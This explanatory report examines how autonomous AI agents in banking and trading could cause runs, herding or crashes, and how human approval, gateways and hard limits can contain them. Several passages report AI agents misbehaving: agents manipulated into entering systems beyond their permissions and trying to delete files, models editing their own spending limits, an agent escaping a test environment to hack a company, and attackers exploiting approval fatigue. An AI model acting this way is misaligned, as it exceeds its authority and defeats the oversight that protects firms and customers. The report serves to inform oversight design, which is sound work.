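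According to Business Quarter, the Committee thinks widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up the movement of savings and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent does what its owner intended. In the Saturday-night example, each agent found its customer a better rate, and the bank ran short of cash because they all did so at once. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this danger.

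The Committee is also concerned about agents that don't work as intended. Head Topics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a summary of a German newspaper report, quotes the Committee as calling reliable behaviour one of the central challenges, especially when models can start actions without human involvement. It wants it to be clear who is liable for fraud or errors, and sees open questions about compensation when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

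The Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited for now. It wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority and independence. Separately, the Bank is studying trading agents in simulated markets through Project Logos. Limited use gives banks time to prepare and is a good reason not to treat Barr's warning as a description of the present.

Banks have less control over the risk from agents that manage deposits than over the risk from agents on their own treasury desks. A bank can decide whether an agent manages its own payments, and can start by letting it only make recommendations, but customers decide whether agents manage their savings. Even a bank with no agents in its treasury could face a run if its customers' agents moved their deposits elsewhere. To judge that risk, a supervisor would need to know what share of each bank's deposits agents can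 move without asking the customer, and how many of those agents use the same model or follow the same interest-rate tables.

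## Could many trading agents together cause a market fall?

Many trading agents could cause a market fall if they all sold at once, much as savers' agents could drain a bank by moving deposits at the same time. There is little direct evidence because, according to Breeden, trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Indirect evidence comes from a crash involving older trading programs and from simulated markets.

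### The argument, step by step

Suppose 1,000 funds own shares in the same company and let agents trade them without human sign-off. Most of the agents run on two or three LLMs and read the same news service. The service reports that the company has overstated its sales, and 700 agents decide to sell. Their orders push the price down by 4%. The other 300 have instructions to sell any holding that loses 3%, so they sell too. Because no human has to approve these orders, nobody checks whether the report is true. This is an example of herding, in which many market participants take the same action at the same time.

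The size of the fall depends on how strongly the agents react to falling prices. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. The total fall is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which adds up to 2%. If every 1% fall leads to another 0.9%, the total is 10%. If it leads to another 1% or more, the price keeps falling until the agents run out of shares, other investors start buying or an exchange halts trading.

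Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

| Step | What the evidence shows | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar models or data reach similar conclusions | Several LLMs did so in tests | Firms' own instructions and data won't make their agents differ much |
| Similar orders move the price | This happens regularly in real markets | Agents will control enough money |
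| The fall triggers more selling | Older programs have done this in real markets | LLM agents will also sell because prices are falling |
| Nobody pauses the selling | Some agents can already trade without approval | Exchanges' automatic halts will fail or come too late |

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

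Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Within the previous 12 months the company had taken more than five hours to sell at least as many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

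High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts, but such firms rarely hold a position for long. At 2:41 they began to sell as well, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. They then passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which caused the company's program to sell more. By 2:45:27, the futures had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

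One second later, the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. Soon after trading resumed, the price began to recover.

The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares had programs that stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but it left the market with too few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to more normal levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at these extreme prices.

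Debate about the cause continued after the joint report. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) says the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value and cites it as an example of similar algorithms acting together. However, the investment company's program and the high-frequency traders' programs followed quite different rules. The crash is good evidence that automated selling can trigger more automated selling, but weaker evidence that shared models cause crashes.

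The crash also happened too fast for many LLM agents to take part directly. An agent that needs four minutes per decision, as TradingAgents did, could have acted about once during the steepest fall. Agents could still start a similar crash by handing large orders to faster programs.

### Do better models behave more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios to test whether they respond similarly. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, since any sensible trader tends to buy shares that look cheap, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

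The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more similarly they behaved. A statistical model based on the pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company explained 48% of the variation in correlation across pairs with one measure of capability and 58% with another. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator therefore can't assume that funds using Claude and funds using Gemini will balance each other out.

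This matters because adding more agents only cancels out their independent quirks. Suppose the remaining part of each agent's trading has a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ with the others. The variance of the average across N agents is then:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same. In the test, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a group, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With 100 independent agents, the variance would be about 0.0002. With a correlation of 0.48, it would be 0.0101, nearly 50 times as much.

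The remaining correlation didn't necessarily reflect mistakes. Two models that both responded sensibly to the analysts' views would also be correlated, and more capable models may read the same evidence more accurately. The sample was also small, and each model appeared in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs were not independent. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

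### When all the agents read the same false story

Ross and colleagues then ran a separate simulation to see how LLM traders affect a market. It had one share, a market maker that quoted prices, and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The researchers gradually replaced the noise traders with agents running on one LLM, until only the LLM agents and the market maker were left.

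When the agents had an accurate estimate of the share's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. Their similarity helped, because they all bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive.

In another version, every agent read eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agent to use a lower one. Suppose the share costs $100 when its true value jumps to $120. An agent that believes the comments will value it at $84 to $90 and sell, although it should buy. When only LLM agents traded, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders.

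| Model | Average pricing error with accurate information | Share of orders in the right direction with false comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Lite version for the pricing error) | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.10 | 42% |

When the comments were neutral, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the worst result in both columns. This fits the paper's title, but the comparison covers only three models. Ross and colleagues attribute the differences in pricing error to the size of the order each model placed when the price was wrong, which has little to do with intelligence. They also didn't use the simulation to test whether the higher correlation among capable models makes markets less stable. They inferred this by combining the simulation with the earlier scenarios.

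The false comments were also an extreme test. They were unanimous, appeared in every round and included instructions on how to trade. In a real market, the company might deny the story, and investors who didn't believe it could buy the shares cheaply. The simulation had no such investors when LLM agents did all the trading.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a related mathematical argument that if many agents share a model, a flaw in it is a common risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. The risk grows if agents copy one another, especially if they do so more under stress. Their example figures are illustrative, and they leave it to others to estimate the size of the danger from real data. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur. But if capable models from different companies behave alike, as Ross and colleagues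 found, using models from several companies may reduce the risk less than Nagaraj and Lee hope.

### When agents herded less than people

A Federal Reserve study found that AI agents were less inclined than people to follow the crowd. Following the crowd can make sense. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, its price stays at $50, and each trader gets a private hint about its value that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy, probably because their hints pointed to $100. The third trader's hint points to $0. Two hints for $100 and one for $0 still leave a 70% chance that the share is worth $100, so she should buy too. Everyone after her has the same reason to buy, so two hints can set off a long run of purchases.

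Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four LLMs as the traders. Traders acted one at a time and could see earlier trades. In one version, the price adjusted fully after each trade, so traders always did best by following their own hint. In the other, the price adjusted too slowly, so they sometimes did better by copying earlier trades.

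| Behaviour | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint, price adjusted fully | 46% | 61% |
| Ignored their own hint, price adjusted fully | 31% | 10% |
| Followed their own hint, price adjusted slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Ignored their own hint, price adjusted slowly | 29% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the agents acted on one kind of hint but did not trade on the other. When they ignored their hints and traded anyway, they always traded against the crowd.

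In about two thirds of their explanations, the agents used only their own hint and ignored the information in earlier trades, so they were not simply wiser than the professionals. For example, one agent with a bad hint bought at $15.52 because it calculated that the share was worth $30. But four of the six previous traders had sold and only one had bought, which was strong evidence that the share was worthless. When the price adjusted slowly, the agents never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions.

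A firm that wants its agents to make money would try to correct their reluctance to herd. Hansen and Lee tested the effect of doing so by telling the agents when herding would be profitable. In the version with slow price changes, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The reluctance could therefore disappear as firms improve their agents.

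The researchers also changed the colours of the hints. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents behaved much as before. With the colours reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. This wasn't herding under the study's definition, because no agent was copying another, but in a real market a thousand copies of that model would all have made the same mistake. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have this problem.

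### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the agents knew and what the researchers counted as herding.

| Design | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A private hint for each trader | The same comments for every agent |
| Trading | One trader at a time | Many traders in each round |
| Similar behaviour means | Ignoring one's own hint to follow earlier trades | Responding alike, beyond the reaction to the price gap |
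| Comparison | Finance professionals | Traders that act at random |

Both results can be true, because agents can make the same trade without copying each other. Suppose 100 agents each trade only on their own hint, which is right 70% of the time. With separate hints, about 70 agents will trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one. If all 100 read the same hint, they will place identical orders, and there is a 30% chance that all of them will be wrong. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) argues that as AI spreads, more decision-makers will rely on a common signal instead of independent evidence, which makes runs of identical actions more likely. Traders who realise this could give such a run less weight, because ten purchases based on one news report are no stronger evidence than one.

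How an agent trades can also depend on the other traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that leading LLMs normally traded on a share's underlying value, but switched to following price trends when they traded among trend-followers. Agents tested alone could therefore look steadier than they would be in a falling market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents in an all-AI simulation traded more directly on their expectations than people do. A person may expect a fall and still hesitate, which slows the selling.

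del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran market experiments in which each LLM's decisions affected the market that the others faced. As Hansen and Lee summarise the results, the LLMs were not strictly rational, but their answers varied less than people's.

However, models given the same prompt in the trading contests traded at very different rates. Such differences could spread out selling in a crisis, although models that usually trade differently might still react the same way to alarming news.

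### Traders that learn not to compete

Agents can also learn to act together without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, rather than LLMs. Each program keeps a table of how well every possible trade has paid in each situation. It tries some trades at random and gradually settles on those with the best results.

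The traders in the simulation have private information about an asset's value, but their buying pushes up the price. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to about $106.67 and each makes about $1,110. If both hold back and buy only 250, the price stops at $105 and each makes $1,250. But either trader could then make $1,406 by buying 375 while the other still buys 250, which would cut the other's profit to $938.

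The learning programs nevertheless held back and made more than the competitive profit. In some simulated markets, a sharp price move revealed that a program had traded too aggressively. The others then traded aggressively for a while too, which made it unprofitable to stop holding back. In markets with more random trading, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Large trades had more volatile results, so a program might stop making them after an unlucky loss and never learn that they were profitable on average. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

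All the traders used the same algorithm. Dou and colleagues say this helped them to collude but was not essential.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair given the word's ordinary meaning, but the extra profit still comes at other investors' expense. Dou and colleagues point out that competition law focuses on communication and shared intent, so regulators may have few grounds to act.

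In the study, collusion reduced liquidity. A sudden wave of sales lowers prices further in a less liquid market, whoever starts it. The study did not simulate a crash, and when its traders switched to aggressive trading, they pushed the price closer to the asset's true value, rather than away from it as a panic would.

### What simulations can't settle

None of these simulations can show how likely a crash is, which depends partly on how much money agents will control and how much their owners' instructions differ. A pension fund's agent might have to keep shares for years, while a hedge fund's agent might sell within minutes. Real investors also change their behaviour after a loss, and some keep cash ready to buy when others panic. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

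Gong argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the AI models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern their agents. If so, testing a model in isolation will miss most of the danger. But Gong's market model is theoretical, and the paper's data don't validate it as a whole.

In June 2026, the BIS launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build their own test market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare portfolio managers based on LLMs with others that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The plans also include testing whether agents amplify price moves under stress, and whether interventions change their behaviour. The project could show which designs are dangerous, but supervisors would have to find out from firms how many of them use those designs.

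### Should exchanges halt the whole market?

Breeden asks whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move, whoever caused it, while a market-wide kill switch could stop the agents without halting other trading.

US markets already have circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% during the day, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The thresholds were higher in 2010, so that year's flash crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. In March 2020, the 7% rule halted trading on four days. The index closed below the level that had triggered the halt on three of those days and above it on the other.

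A trading halt gives people time to check a rumour and decide whether to buy. The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for fast programs, but too short for a person or for an LLM agent that takes minutes to decide. Fifteen minutes would give both a chance to reconsider. But an agent that rereads the same false report may reach the same conclusion again.

The main objection to trading halts is that the prospect of one can hasten selling. If the market has fallen by 6% and will close if the fall reaches 7%, an investor who may need cash has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading paused within 15 minutes of the opening, and the market hit the 7% limit about two minutes after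 it reopened. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Share prices were already weak, so the rule may not have caused all the selling.

Agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can watch the threshold constantly and place an order at almost no cost. If many of them calculate that they should sell before a 7% fall halts trading, the rush might start when the market is down 5%. A short pause gives them less reason to rush than a closure for the rest of the day, because they can trade again soon. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so investors had good reason to expect the second halt soon after the first.

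A kill switch that stopped only agents would let people keep trading, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers. When the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulation had accurate information, they kept the price close to the share's true value, so switching them off would have made the price less accurate. The exchange would also need to know which orders came from agents, but if an agent trades through a customer's ordinary brokerage account, its orders may look the same as the customer's.

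## How well does human approval catch errors?

Circuit breakers and kill switches act after agents have sent their orders. Human sign-off can stop a bad order before it is sent, but only if the approver notices the error. Two cases at Citigroup show that approvers sometimes miss enormous errors. Neither involved an AI agent, but a court and two regulators reconstructed them in unusual detail.

### Three approvals for $894 million

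Citibank collected Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. The Second Circuit appeals court explains how the error happened in its ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

In Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to the manual, staff had to enter that account's number in three fields. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only one, so Flexcube sent the principal out by default.

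Citibank required three people to approve the transaction: the employee who entered it, a second who checked it and a senior manager. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. The manager wrote, "Looks good, please proceed." Flexcube then displayed a warning to the checker that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. The checker clicked "yes" because the interest was meant to leave.

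Extra approvers help most when they make different mistakes. If three people each miss one error in ten, independently of one another, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if they share a misunderstanding, as the approvers at Citibank did, the second and third approvals add almost nothing. Software could have caught the Citibank error by comparing the payment with the money Revlon had sent, because Revlon had sent only enough for the interest and the payment was about 115 times as large.

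The checker who had approved the transaction the evening before found the mistake the next morning, during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. The checker spotted it quickly once there was a record of what had left the bank.

Citibank asked for its money back that afternoon. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. The loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the payment was worth far more than the debt. In 2021 a district court let them keep the money, relying on a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken repayment. The appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022 and sent the case back, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

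### 711 warnings in London

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the order's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price. The total therefore appeared as −58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

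A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, without scrolling down.

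| Stage | What people did | What the software did | Orders still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The trader used the wrong field | Showed a misleading total in one field | $444 billion |
| Warnings | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | The trader saw the $196 billion total and clicked "OK" | Blocked another seven orders worth $7 billion | $189 billion |
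| Trading | Two monitoring teams failed to alert the trader | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Discovery | The trader cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after entering the warnings screen | Cancelled what remained | None |

By then the broker had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the broker lost $48 million. The Bank of England reports that the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

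Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value. But they still let through far more than the trader intended, because the London desk had no hard block on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA says such a block would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

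Human monitoring did little better than the warnings. One team, covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the error on a separate risk screen, which showed a rapidly growing bet on falling prices instead of a bet on rising ones.

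The London case is weaker evidence against independent approval than the Revlon case, in which a second and a third person reviewed the payment and also missed the error. Neither regulator's notice on the London case describes a second person approving the order, and a colleague seeing the $196 billion figure for the first time might have stopped it.

Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that became public between 2014 and 2022. But nobody publishes a list of mistaken transfers that approvers stopped, so we can't calculate from such cases what share of errors approvers catch.

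### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

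The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Approval screens often make refusing more work too, since approving takes one click but refusing means writing a reason and perhaps calling a supplier.

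*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A credit officer who opens the bakery's file and finds "approve" at the top may look for reasons to agree. The bank could hide the agent's recommendation until the officer has written down a view, but that would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

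Evidence of automation bias is much weaker in studies that test experts on realistic tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly.

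This is encouraging for a treasurer who approves five large payments a day and knows the suppliers. It is less encouraging for an employee who has to get through hundreds of an agent's requests before going home, because that employee has much the same reason to hurry as the online workers did.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

An approver can also make an agent's results worse by refusing good transactions. Sign-off should therefore be judged by whether the approver and the agent together do better than the agent alone.

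In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. Researchers usually call a g of 0.5 medium-sized.

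| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. In one experiment, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI system alone. In a bird identification experiment with the same design, the AI system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are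 good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them different from those in the earlier study. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on a much smaller set of 171 measurements. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular bank's approvers will do.

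The lending experiments point in a similar direction, since people improved on a model mainly when they knew something it didn't.

Average performance is a poor measure of what sign-off is worth, because it can count a small error and a catastrophe equally. Suppose five of an agent's 1,000 payments are wrong and would cost £10,000 each. An approver stops three of the five but also wrongly holds up 20 good payments, at a cost of £200 each. The number of wrong decisions rises from five to 22, so accuracy falls. Yet the approver has prevented £30,000 of losses at a cost of £4,000, before wages. A firm that keeps human sign-off to prevent rare disasters should therefore measure the losses it prevents, not how often the approver is right.

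Dividing the work may help more than having a person repeat the agent's whole decision. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the researchers say experiments still need to test it. For the steel payment, the agent could check the invoice against the delivery note while the treasurer calls the supplier about a changed account number.

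### How many approvals can people handle?

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.5% of them are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each action and catch 60% of the errors. The reviews would take about 333 hours a day, which is 42 people working eight hours each without a break. They would catch 30 of the day's 50 errors and miss the other 20.

Each reviewer would see 240 actions a day, of which about one would be wrong. It's hard to stay alert for something that rare, so people get used to clicking "approve" and stop reading. Developers call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability. Attackers may learn to exploit it, for instance by making an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the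 one that steals money.

Reviewing more actions can make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who receives five requests still reads each one, while a reviewer who receives hundreds is approving them by habit when the dangerous one arrives. It treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, which a firm can waste on routine actions.

The table below adds two alternatives to the first example. Its catch rates are also invented, to show how the trade-off works.

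| Policy | Actions reviewed | Time for each | Reviewers needed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 42 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Review everything in a hurry | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 7 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
| Review the riskiest 5% | 500 | 10 minutes | 11 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 14 |

The selective policy catches more errors with about a quarter of the staff, but only if the firm is good at choosing which actions to review. If the 500 riskiest actions contained only 30 of the 50 errors, 23 errors would get through, slightly more than when people review everything.

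A firm may not be able to tell from its records that its reviewers have stopped paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything goes visibly wrong. If a reviewer approves every request for six months, either the agent made no mistakes or the reviewer missed them all. The firm can test its reviewers by adding harmless errors to the queue, such as an invoice with a wrong account number that the payment system will refuse anyway. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 test errors, their catch rate is roughly 60%.

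### When approval is worth having

Approval works best when there are few cases and a lot at stake in each. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays 400 invoices a month and needs the treasurer's approval only for payments above £100,000 or to a new account. If ten payments meet those criteria, spending 15 minutes on each would take her only two and a half hours a month.

A person approving an agent's actions needs enough time to check them. A treasurer can take an afternoon to check a supplier payment due within 30 days, but if a dealer takes that long over an order, the price may move. For long tasks in which an agent plans and acts continually, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction". A person could still review the agent's plan before it starts, as long as the plan describes what the agent will do in enough detail.

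Approvers should get their information from somewhere other than the agent. In both Citigroup cases, a person who had let the error through found it later by looking at a separate record, which was the payments that had left the bank in one case and the desk's overall position in the other. So the treasurer should open the invoice herself or call the supplier instead of relying on the agent's summary.

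A person who sees only part of a problem can make it worse. The PRA describes an earlier incident at the London broker. In May 2018, a client's transaction required the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares. They didn't notice the rejected sale until the market had closed. The purchase pushed up the share price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

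Finally, the approver must be able to refuse without being penalised. A dealer whose bonus depends on the volume of trades has a reason to let a doubtful order through. The options on the screen also matter. The London trader could only override all the soft warnings or cancel the whole basket. Developers using Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, can ask for a simple confirmation or let a person change the details of an action before it goes ahead. An approver who thinks an order is ten times too large could then correct the size without starting again.

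## Which controls can take over the work of a sign-off?

When a person approves a transaction, the firm gets a delay, a second look, proof of authority, a chance to refuse and a record of who decided. A firm that drops the approval can replace most of these, but it needs a different control for each.

| What approval provides | Control that can replace it | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
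| Delay | A holding period before money leaves | Errors that nobody looks for in that time |
| Second look | An automatic comparison with records the agent can't change | Errors in those records |
| Proof of authority | Credentials that work only for certain actions, payees and amounts | A bad payment within those bounds |
| Refusal | Hard limits and a kill switch | Dangers that nobody foresaw or noticed |
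| Accountability | A log, and a named owner for each agent | The judgement of someone who has read the file |

A holding period suits payments and loans. The manufacturer's bank could hold any payment to a new account for 24 hours and message the treasurer. If the payment is right, she does nothing and it goes out the next day. British banks can already delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holding a trade for a day makes less sense, because the price will have moved.

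An automatic second check works best if it uses different evidence from the agent's. Software can compare the account number on an invoice with the one the treasurer verified last year, and the amount with the purchase order. If the software only rereads the same invoice, a forged one will get past both the agent and the check.

A log should record what the agent read, which version of the model and prompt it used, what it proposed and what each check decided. Separate software has to write the log, because an agent's own account of its reasons can be wrong. The agent's owner should be an employee who receives the alerts, can tighten the limits and has to explain any losses. Someone who owns 200 agents will probably know little about any of them.

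No control is a good substitute for a person who can refuse a transaction for a reason that no rule foresaw. No lending limit would have blocked the bakery's loan on the grounds that a supermarket was opening across the street. A kill switch doesn't help until someone notices that something is wrong. A firm can reduce the losses from such mistakes by keeping an agent's transactions small and reversible, and it can send large or unusual ones to a person.

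### Why limits belong outside the model

A limit written into a prompt is only one of the pieces of text that affect what the model does. Suppose there is a reason to exceed a £50,000 limit 500 times a day, and the model stays within the limit on 99.9% of those occasions. It will break the limit about once every two days. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the order with £50,000 will give the right answer every time.

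Outsiders can also manipulate a model into ignoring its instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that its AI agents could be manipulated and could try to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent's credentials don't work on those systems, the attempt fails even if the agent has been manipulated.

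A limit is outside the model only if the agent has no way around it. A firm can put a separate program, often called a gateway, between the agent and the broker, and give only the gateway the broker's password. If the agent also had the password, it could send orders directly to the broker. The agent must also be unable to edit the limits. Most of the models that Cornell Tech and Yale tested on digital wallets could edit theirs.

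Even a limit enforced by separate software may fail if the agent can break into that software. A Reuters report carried by CNA says an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A limit is therefore safer on the broker's or bank's own computers than on the computer where the agent runs.

An external limit still depends on correct data and settings. If a gateway can't find a price, as happened when the data feed failed at Citigroup's London broker, it should reject the order.

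### One order, check by check

Suppose a fund's agent wants to buy 400 shares at no more than £24 each, for a total of £9,600. A gateway could process the order as follows:

1. It confirms that nobody has activated the kill switch, and that the agent's credentials and mandate are still valid.
2. It checks that the order states a quantity and a maximum price, and has a reference number that the agent hasn't used before. This catches an agent that sends the same order twice.
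3. It looks up the share on the list of permitted instruments.
4. It compares £9,600 with the cap on a single order, and £24 with the latest price from a feed that the agent doesn't control.
5. It works out what the agent's total holdings and spending would be if this order and every pending order went through.
6. It compares the order with the fund's own records, for example to see whether the fund already holds as much of this share as it wants.
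7. If the order meets a condition for human approval, the gateway holds it and shows the approver its own figures instead of the agent's summary.
8. After an approval, it repeats the checks on price, totals and the kill switch, because all of them may have changed while the order waited. It then sends exactly the order that the person approved.
9. The broker and the exchange run their own checks.

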